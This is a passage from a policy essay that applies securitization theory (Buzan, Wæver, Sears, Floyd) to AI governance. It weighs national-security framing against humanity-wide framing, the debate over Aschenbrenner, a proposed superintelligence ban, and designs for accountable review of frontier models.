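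Buzan and Wæver came to suspect that this view missed something above the level of states. In the Cold War, each side claimed to defend a way of life larger than any one country, and governments treated many local rivalries as part of that larger conflict. Buzan and Wæver call such a pattern of linked securitizations a security constellation. A macrosecuritization, which claims to defend something larger than a single state, can restrain the rivalries beneath it if it is strong enough. That possibility appeals to people who worry about AI, but in the Cold War a common enemy held each camp together.

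Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that states and civilizations last longer as referent objects because each faces a clearly defined other, which strengthens its members' sense of who they are. Humanity has no such other. A superintelligent machine with its own goals could become one, but no such machine exists yet, whereas a state can already define itself against a rival such as China.

### Sears's ten cases

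Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, wrote his doctoral thesis on the pattern in earlier attempts to protect humanity that fell short, which he called macrosecuritization failure. This happens when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do not do enough to reduce or neutralize the danger.

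Sears considered ten cases. In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023) sorts most of them by whether the great powers agreed that the threat required extraordinary action. They agreed in the cases of the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons and nuclear winter, but not in those of international control of atomic energy, climate change (which Sears considered twice, as global warming and as the "climate emergency"), the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, AI, and the loss of biodiversity. The ozone hole counts at least partly as a case of agreement.

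Sears's explanation appears in the abstract of his thesis, which *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, reproduces. No world body has the authority to act for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers, whose leaders hear two competing accounts of the danger. In one, humanity is at risk and states must protect it together. In the other, the nation is at risk from its rivals. Efforts to protect humanity fail when the national account prevails, because leaders then fear "the Other" more than the shared danger. Sears thought that three things decide which account wins:

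- how stable the balance of power between states is
- how much influence people with a stake in the issue have over their own governments
- what political leaders believe about the threat

He studied only three cases closely: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards. The first was a failure, the second was a success, and the third had no outcome yet when he wrote, so his detailed comparison depends mostly on the first two.

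Belfield, who works on existential risk at Cambridge, questions whether even the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated afterwards and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Sears could still count the convention as a success because the great powers agreed to it, but then agreement is not enough to keep humanity safe. Otherwise, he has no successes among the cases he studied in depth. Belfield also asks about the limits on missile defences, which are not among the ten cases but which he considers an excellent example of cooperation between great powers.

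Defining "failure" as states doing too little causes a further problem, because failure then leaves humanity in danger by definition. The claim that needs evidence is that national framing causes the failure. To test it without circular reasoning, a researcher has to establish which framing prevailed without looking at what the states eventually did.

Rivalry between states could also cause both the national language and the failure. The first cause Sears lists is the balance of power, which no choice of words can change. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also point to the structure of world politics. They use the cases of nuclear weapons and climate change to argue that policy makers in a system of states tend to "eternalize" global threats, meaning that they live with them as permanent conditions. If they are right, persuading officials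 to describe AI as a threat to humanity might change little beyond what those officials say.

The cases also differ in what states had to give up. Armed forces used some of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, for example to put out aircraft fires, but the chemicals gave no country much advantage over its rivals, and manufacturers could replace most of them. AI could give a country such an advantage and has no obvious substitute, so states would give up much more. Ten cases are too few to separate the effect of framing from the effect of such differences.

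### The argument against Aschenbrenner

In 2024 the critic who counted the words in *Situational Awareness* used Sears's finding to argue that the essay was dangerous as well as mistaken. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Calling AI a matter of national security does more than describe it. If officials accept the description, they will take measures that they would otherwise have rejected, such as a crash programme to build AGI.
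2. Officials who want to protect the nation seek superiority and deterrence. Officials who want to protect humanity seek mutual restraint.
3. A government cannot put both first, so the two framings compete.
4. In the past, states failed to deal with threats to humanity when the national framing won among the great powers.
5. Aschenbrenner promotes the national framing, with China as the threat.
6. Experts on AI safety have enough influence for their choice of framing to matter.
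7. His essay therefore makes it more likely that states will fail to protect humanity from AI.

The critic is largely right about what Aschenbrenner promotes. The evidence for Aschenbrenner's influence is mixed, since officials began to speak of an arms race but Congress never funded the race to AGI that he expected. The historical claim has all the weaknesses of Sears's study. The critic called national framing "definitionally" dangerous, but conceded that the wording was poor after a reader objected that nobody can prove a fact about the world by definition. The critic also granted that states might sometimes act effectively even where macrosecuritization fails.

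Aschenbrenner argues in his defence that a lead would give the United States time to be careful. The critic replies that a government would first have to stop seeing AI as a race, after years of using that race to justify the effort. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and American officials feared a missile gap that did not exist. These examples show how hard it is for a security establishment to notice that it is ahead, but not that it would ignore a danger from its own technology, which is the situation Aschenbrenner has in mind.

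The critic instead proposes an international moratorium on AGI, and argues for it partly from Aschenbrenner's own assumptions. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, any great power that came close to building it would have reason to fear an attack from a rival. Both sides might then prefer that nobody build it. An agreement should also be easier to reach now than in 1946, when the Soviet Union would not forgo the bomb while the United States already had it, because neither side yet has superintelligence or can be sure of winning the race to build it. And if AGI requires an enormous state programme, as Aschenbrenner expected, governments can avoid it by not starting one.

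The last point is weaker now that private companies have paid for the leading models without a state programme. A moratorium would have to stop work that is already under way and from which investors expect to profit. The critic thought a moratorium would still be easier than acting on climate change, because it would affect far fewer people and AI companies, unlike oil companies, had publicly acknowledged the worst danger. But those companies have kept building more capable models despite acknowledging it.

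*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a journal article that builds on Sears, explains why people might recognize a danger and continue anyway. When the atomic bomb was new, people did not agree that it threatened humanity's existence. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb and could not easily give it up.

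AI may follow the same course. The summary uses a comparison from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned of extinction from AI, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one before, but the top rung kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung is the top, so the next step may always look worth taking. The comparison supports acting early, but it also explains why warnings of a threat to humanity might fail even if everyone believed them.

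Some readers who shared the critic's fears still preferred to work with national security officials. One argued that Republicans were unlikely to listen to anyone else about AI safety. Events in 2026 partly support this view, because the Trump administration rejected most talk of safety but let the NSA test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### National measures that protect other countries

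The claim that the two framings must compete is the weakest part of the argument against Aschenbrenner. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a distinction from Buzan and Wæver to show that the framings sometimes support each other. When two governments define the same thing as a threat, steps one takes to protect itself can also protect the other, but when they define each other as the threat, those steps usually endanger the other.

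A government that fears terrorists will use AI to develop a biological weapon might require AI companies to limit what their models can do in biology, and require firms that sell custom DNA to check their orders more carefully. It would do this to protect its own citizens, but the rules would make an attack harder everywhere. Most governments also want to be the only body in their territory that can use large-scale force, so they share an interest in keeping such weapons from private groups.

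According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, states gave up their biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States ended its own programme to reduce the risk that its adversaries would acquire such weapons. This is awkward for Sears, because his best example of success began with the kind of national calculation that he blamed for failures. The Soviet programme, however, shows the limit of relying on a shared interest, because Soviet leaders judged their interests differently and the Americans had already disarmed.

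Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect of securitization depends less on whom a government wants to protect than on what it fears and which measures it takes. A government that fears cyberattacks, engineered diseases or uncontrollable AI will often help others by protecting itself, while one that mainly fears losing a race will spend more, take less care and find agreements harder to reach. The critic of Aschenbrenner partly concedes this, writing that national framing leads to faster development unless officials see AGI itself as the threat.

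The encryption pause of late 2026 fits the first description. American officials apparently acted to protect American secrets, but the same encryption protects people in every country, so they also benefit if nobody publishes an attack before replacements are in place. But people abroad do not know what the companies found, and the NSA could still use an unfixed weakness to read their messages.

In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that efforts to protect humanity can succeed only if states present them as serving their own national security. But this has not been enough for nuclear weapons, the paper's subject. A large nuclear war would destroy the states that fight it, so abolition should already appeal to them, yet they continue to rely on deterrence. Lewis-Jones argues that they do so because nuclear weapons have become part of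 how they see themselves. AI has had less time to become part of a country's identity, although officials who say their country must win the AI race may be speeding this up.

### Emergencies in humanity's name

Anyone who says that AI could end human life, and that preventing this must come before other goals, is also making a securitizing move. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) make this objection to Sears, who had proposed a security policy to protect humanity as a whole. They fear that "humanity" would hide the interests of whoever claimed to speak for it, and that a global security elite would provide this protection through existing hierarchies. States have invoked "humanity" before while denying that some people were fully human. In a 2020 conversation that Belfield quotes, Sears himself asked who defines humanity and for what ends, and admitted that his own work glossed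 over differences.

Hobson and Corry also worry about treating risks as threats. A government can aim to defeat a threat, but emergency measures against every condition that might someday endanger humanity would have no obvious limit.

Hobson and Corry illustrate where this leads with the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2019. In it, some future technology makes mass destruction easy. They describe his remedy as "pervasive planetary surveillance and pre-emptive global micro-policing". Bostrom presented the danger as a hypothesis, but his proposal shows how far protection might have to go if a few people with ordinary equipment could destroy civilization.

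Other warnings come with much smaller demands. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" and compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the statement as threat-based macrosecuritization because it presents AI as a mortal danger that needs urgent, unusual action. But it named no measure, so supporters of aviation-style safety rules and supporters of a worldwide ban could equally sign it. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings held in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, also warned of a danger to humanity. They asked for joint research and a "prudent international governance regime", which is closer to precaution than to emergency rule.

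In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the warning into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again called for a pause and a ban.

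| | Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Bostrom, 2019 | Sanders, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Human extinction through AI | Technology that makes mass destruction easy | Superintelligent AI |
| Measure | None named | Worldwide surveillance and preventive policing | A ban, a pause and a new federal department |
| Who would gain power | Nobody in particular | Whoever ran the surveillance | The new department |
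| Openness | Public statement | Would depend on who ran it | Public bill, open to amendment and challenge in court |

Supporters of a ban can reply that they want legislation, which is ordinary politics even when its purpose is drastic. Anyone can read the bill, legislators can amend it, and companies could challenge it in court. A ban also needs less secrecy than a race, because people have to know a rule to obey it, whereas a government that wants to win has reason to hide its progress. If rival countries accept the same limits, none gains an advantage over the others.

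This is a good reply about the bill, but it is weaker on enforcement, because somebody has to check that companies and foreign governments are not secretly breaking their promises. The critic's own proposal depends on the great powers watching each other closely enough to detect a secret project, and on an implied threat of force against cheaters. Inspectors could work under published rules and report publicly, but intelligence agencies would probably do much of the watching and would not publish their methods. A moratorium could therefore bring back some of the secrecy and concentrated power that its supporters want to avoid.

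The words "national emergency", which Sanders used in a speech to demand action, carry a separate risk. In American law, a president who declares a national emergency gains powers that Congress finds very hard to take back. If Trump or a later president took up the phrase, those powers would go to the executive, not to the legislature that Sanders was addressing. The bill's breadth is another problem, because it could outlaw precursors to a technology that nobody has built. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in its headline that the ban "would criminalize today's AI". In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

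### The test in autumn 2026

In September 2026 leaders of AI companies called for AI development to slow down. This threatened their revenue far more than signing a one-sentence statement about extinction, because their businesses depend on selling better models. But a company that slows down alone mainly loses customers to its competitors, so the call would have little effect unless a government or an agreement bound all of them. President Trump rejected the call, citing China. Here the two framings did compete, as Sears would have predicted, and the national framing prevailed.

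Yet the same administration was talking to China about shared dangers. After a summit that month, it announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that this did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

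The principle of human control plausibly fits both framings. Neither government wants weapons it cannot control, and an accident that each mistook for an attack could start a war, so each can support the principle out of self-interest. A channel for discussing incidents also makes sense between governments that intend to remain rivals. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe this kind of shared national interest, which does not require either leader to put humanity first.

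But governments can use this language without changing their policies. The book *Chinese Macrosecuritization* examines how China has used claims about humanity, civilization and nature since the Cold War, on subjects that include nuclear weapons and climate. A Chinese appeal to a common human interest is therefore not new and is weak evidence of a change in policy. American officials can also favour human control of weapons while building them as fast as possible.

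Bessent's version would be more demanding, since requiring a human to take part in every military decision would exclude some weapons that react faster than people can. Each government would need a way to check that the other was complying with the rule, and software that leaves the decision to a machine can look the same from outside as software that waits for an officer. The public accounts of the Shenzhen talks include no concession by either side on the pace of AI development. The United States, by contrast, ended its biological weapons programme before it had a treaty.

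## When security treatment is justified and how it can be ended

Wæver's call for "less security, more politics" is a presumption that can have exceptions. He, Buzan and de Wilde called desecuritization "preferable in the abstract" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*). But governments have to decide about particular dangers, such as a way to break the encryption on hospital records, and later writers have tried to work out when emergency treatment is right.

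### Whether security treatment is always bad

Wæver thought any securitization has "inevitable negative effects", as Rita Floyd recalls in *Symposium introduction*, part of a set of essays on her own theory. In his view, officials start to argue from necessity, choices narrow and a small elite gains power. Claudia Aradau went further, arguing that securitization is bad by nature because it always rushes decisions and turns somebody into an enemy.

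Roe (2012), in *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?*, replies that Aradau treats one kind of security as the only kind. In his essay for the symposium, he separates how officials reach a decision from what the decision does to people. A parliament can debate for months and still pass a cruel law. He also describes three ways to deal with a wave of burglaries by disaffected young people. The police can arrest the burglars (elimination), householders can install alarms (management), or the town can open youth centres that prepare the young people for jobs (transformation). Roe thinks much of the security people enjoy comes without violence.

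On this view, guarding model weights needs much less justification than trying to disarm a rival. That seems right, but it does not solve the problem of secrecy. The NSA's tests of AI models are a clear case of management, but outsiders still cannot check them.

Floyd calls the Copenhagen School's preference for desecuritization "impractical in the face of real threats". She agrees that emergency measures do harm, but draws on the ethics of war to set out when a government may still use them. All five of her criteria for starting a securitization must be met, and they are so strict that she accepts that perhaps no real case has ever met them.

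### Floyd's criteria and a government AGI programme

Floyd's theory covers only measures that most reasonable people would find unacceptable in normal times. The programme the commission recommended in 2024 would not qualify, since Congress could have created it by ordinary statute. The theory might apply if a president instead took over the leading laboratories, classified their work and exempted it from outside review in order to reach AGI before China.

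The first criterion is a real threat. Something must be likely enough to endanger the survival or essential character of what the government wants to protect. Aschenbrenner's argument fits this criterion well, because a rival that could disable American nuclear forces could end self-government without killing anyone. The best counterargument is that the commission showed only that China wanted to lead an industry, and countries survive coming second in one. Which side is right depends on disputed facts: how soon superintelligence will arrive, whether it would defeat nuclear deterrence, and whether China is racing to build it.

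What the government protects must also deserve protection. For Floyd, a political order deserves protection if it meets the basic needs of its own people and respects those of outsiders. Defenders of the programme can say that American democracy meets this standard and that a world under the Chinese Communist Party's control would not. Opponents can reply that the programme would expose people in every country to an AI that might escape control, without asking them. Experts dispute how large that danger is, but more evidence would not settle the moral question of whether a state may impose it on foreigners at all.

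Floyd next asks whether officials sincerely intend to protect what they say they are protecting. The government shut down two leading American models in June 2026 at some cost to American business, which is some evidence of sincerity, but it also loosened export controls on AI technology, which counts against it. Officials' motives are also disputed, and a secret programme would hide most of the documents that could reveal them.

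The expected good must then exceed the expected harm, and only the good named in the justification counts. A president who justifies the programme on grounds of defence therefore cannot count new medicines among its benefits. If democratic government is at stake, even a small improvement in its chances of survival could outweigh the harm from years of secrecy. But the programme might speed up the race, provoke an attack on American data centres or cause an accident through haste. Nobody can weigh these benefits and harms with any confidence, because they depend on how China would respond and how hard advanced AI is to control.

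The last criterion, prospect of success, requires the programme to be more likely to avert the threat than less harmful alternatives. Its supporters' best argument is that a government running every laboratory could guard them all like weapons plants and slow them all down at once, which competing companies cannot easily do. But companies have built the leading models without a state programme, Congress could require better security by law, and some companies reportedly paused encryption research when officials asked. The programme looks weakest on this criterion because nobody has shown that milder measures would fail, though a major theft of model weights could change that.

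A securitization that passes all five tests is permitted but not required. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a chapter of a later book, Floyd argues that it becomes a duty once a government has tried less harmful measures and they have demonstrably failed. She makes an exception for cases where it is plainly too late to try them, such as when missiles are already in the air. People who say that the United States must race to AGI usually argue from the size of the danger. On Floyd's account, they would also have to show that ordinary measures had failed, but Congress has so far ordered little more than guidance against theft.

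Ian Loader, a criminologist, doubts that officials would work through such a list in an emergency. Floyd replies that even in the 2020 pandemic, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson's first advice to stay at home with symptoms and Britain's legal lockdown. The 24-hour rush before the June export order supports Loader. But a programme to build AGI would take years, so officials would have plenty of time to work through the list.

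### The practical case for the security label

People who want more oversight of AI often use security arguments because officials listen to such arguments. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) cites the national security risks of Anthropic's Mythos model as grounds for replacing voluntary, developer-led oversight with something more structured. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, similarly cite AI's importance to national security in calling for ordinary politics, in the form of legislation by Congress.

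Security agencies also have skills that civilian regulators lack. The NSA already employs people with clearances whose job is to find flaws in software. According to Rasser, the Commerce Department's testing center had roughly 30 staff in July 2026 and had received about $30 million since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that it needs about $84 million a year.

These figures also count against the claim that the security label brings money. The center stayed small through 18 months in which officials kept talking about an AI race. Its British counterpart spends about ten times as much and grew out of a task force that received £100 million in 2023, when the institute still had "safety" in its name.

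The case for security treatment is strongest when the risk is model theft. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should take responsibility for security at the leading AI laboratories instead of leaving it to the companies. A company has reason to spend too little on security because it bears only part of the loss if a foreign state steals a dangerous model. It also has no intelligence service to warn it of an attack.

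For most other measures, critics can answer that regulators already use them in industries that nobody treats as an emergency.

| Measure | Aviation | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Regulators certify each aircraft design | Companies run clinical trials under official rules |
| Reporting duties | Airlines report accidents and serious incidents | Drug makers report serious unexpected side effects within 15 days |
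| Emergency halt | Regulators can ground a fleet, as they did with Boeing's 737 Max in 2019 | The health secretary can suspend approval of a drug that poses an imminent hazard |
| Outside scrutiny | An independent board investigates accidents and publishes its findings | Outside experts discuss many drugs in public meetings |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make this point about Biden's 2023 order, saying its reporting duties for AI developers would be standard practice in either industry. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* makes the same comparison with drug trials and notes that AI has no equivalent safeguard. Even Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, compared a planned review of AI models to drug approval in May 2026.

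The reply has two limits. First, many of these rules followed disasters. Congress first required evidence of a drug's safety in 1938, a year after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. Someone who expects the first AI disaster to be enormous has good reason to want attention sooner. Second, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede that governments would probably have to securitize AI before they could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. But testing and reporting are much more limited measures, and the security label adds little to the case for them beyond urgency.

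### How an issue leaves security treatment

Encryption shows how argument can help end an issue's treatment as a security matter. In the early 1990s, American export law treated strong encryption as a munition. Software companies complained of lost sales, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that computer code is a form of speech. President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list that year, and officials lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000. The lost sales probably persuaded them more than the free speech argument did. The change was not permanent, since in late 2026 the government was again asking companies to stop work on cryptography.

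In *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), Lene Hansen finds four forms of desecuritization in other scholars' case studies. The most ambitious, which she calls rearticulation, changes politics so much that the two sides stop treating each other as friend or enemy. The American and Chinese governments are far from that on AI.

Routine regulation is a more realistic way to end security treatment. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors under licence, and in 1974 it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but weapons data stayed secret. An AI law could similarly give most testing to a civilian regulator and leave a small classified part with the NSA. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour a gradual version, in which governments first manage AI as a risk and later treat it as an ordinary policy issue.

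But routine can also make security treatment permanent. In her essay on Floyd's theory, law professor Fiona de Londras describes how, 17 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council required every member state to change its criminal law on terrorist financing. The mandates of the Council's counterterrorism bodies have time limits, but the Council always renews them. These measures no longer look exceptional, so there is never an obvious time to end them. Floyd accepts that her theory does not cover such cases. It also would not cover most of what American security agencies did with AI in 2026, since secret testing broke no rule.

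Floyd holds that when the threat itself fades, a government must end the measures, preferably say so in public, and take steps to prevent a relapse. The encryption weakness should matter much less once hospitals and banks have replaced the affected methods. A race with China has no such end point because a rival can always catch up, so officials could cite the race for as long as they liked.

### Designs that would keep deliberation alive

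Rasser's proposal is a response to the June export order, in which officials acted on a claim that nobody had independently confirmed in public. He wants Congress to create an agency that would review each frontier model for 30 days before release. If someone later reported an acute danger, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary restriction. It would have to give the company a written decision within 30 days, and the restriction would lapse if the agency missed that deadline. Remedies would start with a software patch and monitoring, and a company could challenge them in court.

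Three days is very little time to examine a model, but Rasser expects the agency to check one specific claim against results it already holds. That could work for a reported way around a safeguard, though it is less convincing for a kind of danger the earlier review didn't test for.

Such an agency could fall under the control of the White House or of the companies it reviews. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's center took down a web page about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A *Washington Post* report, cited by Lawfare, attributed the removal to White House "sensitivity". Rasser would protect the new agency with fixed, staggered terms for its leaders, public money instead of industry fees, and limits on moving between the agency and industry. The fixed terms may not protect the leaders, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not shield the single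 director of the consumer finance agency from dismissal.

Donohue (2026) argues in *The National Security Administrative State* that judges have become less willing to defer on national security. If so, the right to go to court is more useful than it once was. The two Anthropic rulings point in opposite directions, but even Thayer, who thought Judge Lin decided wrongly, agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". However, appeals mainly protect developers from decisions that are too strict. If the agency approved a dangerous model, its developer would have no reason to sue, and members of the public would struggle to show a court that the approval had harmed them.

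The Federation of American Scientists proposes that government-funded, privately run research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the classified tests, so that the NSA does not both set the test and judge the result. The centers' staff have clearances, and AI developers do not pay them. The Federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which reprints the proposal, estimates 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first and a cost of $30–75 million in the first year. For each standard, the assessors would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that they cannot tell.

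The government is the party most likely to capture the proposed assessors. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes these centers as dependent on federal support and bound to their sponsoring agency in a long-term relationship. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the centers proposed as assessors. The Federation admits that they are "not perfectly insulated". The NSA's director would also keep the final decision and could ignore a classified report without outsiders noticing, unless the law required an explanation to Congress.

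A different sponsor would help. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation proposes a similar center under the Commerce Department. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent auditors with deep, secure access to companies' systems, on the grounds that some details are legitimately confidential and publication alone cannot establish whether a developer's safety claims are true.

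Published criteria address favouritism. The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria, after public comment, that would require a "trusted partner" to have a real role in critical infrastructure, good enough security and a log of how it uses the model. A federal cyber defence partnership founded in 2021 shows what can happen without such rules. It never published its membership criteria and drew its first members largely from the biggest vendors, and its own agency's advisers later asked for clarity. But one proposed criterion, that a partner's commercial advantage should match the public benefit, is loose enough for officials to admit almost anyone they like.

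They can also decline to publish. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration had still not released its framework for reviewing models. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Freedom of information law exempts properly classified material, so the group could win and still receive heavily redacted pages.

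Expiry dates are meant to end measures that outlive their reasons, and Rasser would make his agency seek renewal from Congress. But renewal easily becomes routine. American presidents have extended the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. In 2011 Congress renewed the legal power used for the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which few Americans knew about. After Edward Snowden revealed the collection in 2013, Congress used the next expiry date, in 2015, to end it. An expiry date therefore works best when legislators and the public know what they are renewing.

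Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, can examine information withheld from the public. The NSA's inspector general could check whether officials apply the secret threshold equally to every company. In 2009 five inspectors general published an unclassified report on the warrantless surveillance that President Bush had authorized after September 2001. The report came almost eight years after the surveillance began and left a great deal out, but it confirmed much that outsiders had only been able to suspect. Agencies can ignore inspectors general's recommendations, and presidents can remove them from office. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a judge who later found the dismissals unlawful did not reinstate them.

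Declassification schedules deal with secrets that officials keep out of habit or embarrassment, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its plutonium experiments. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information told officials to set a date or event for release, with ten years as the default. It also let them hold some material much longer, including information that could weaken American codes, and they could use that exception for many AI test results. Even ten years is far too long for AI models, which can be obsolete within two. Tying release to an event would work better. Officials could release a test result when the developer retires the model, and the encryption findings once most systems have changed over. Officials would still decide whether the event had happened, so an inspector general would need the power to check.
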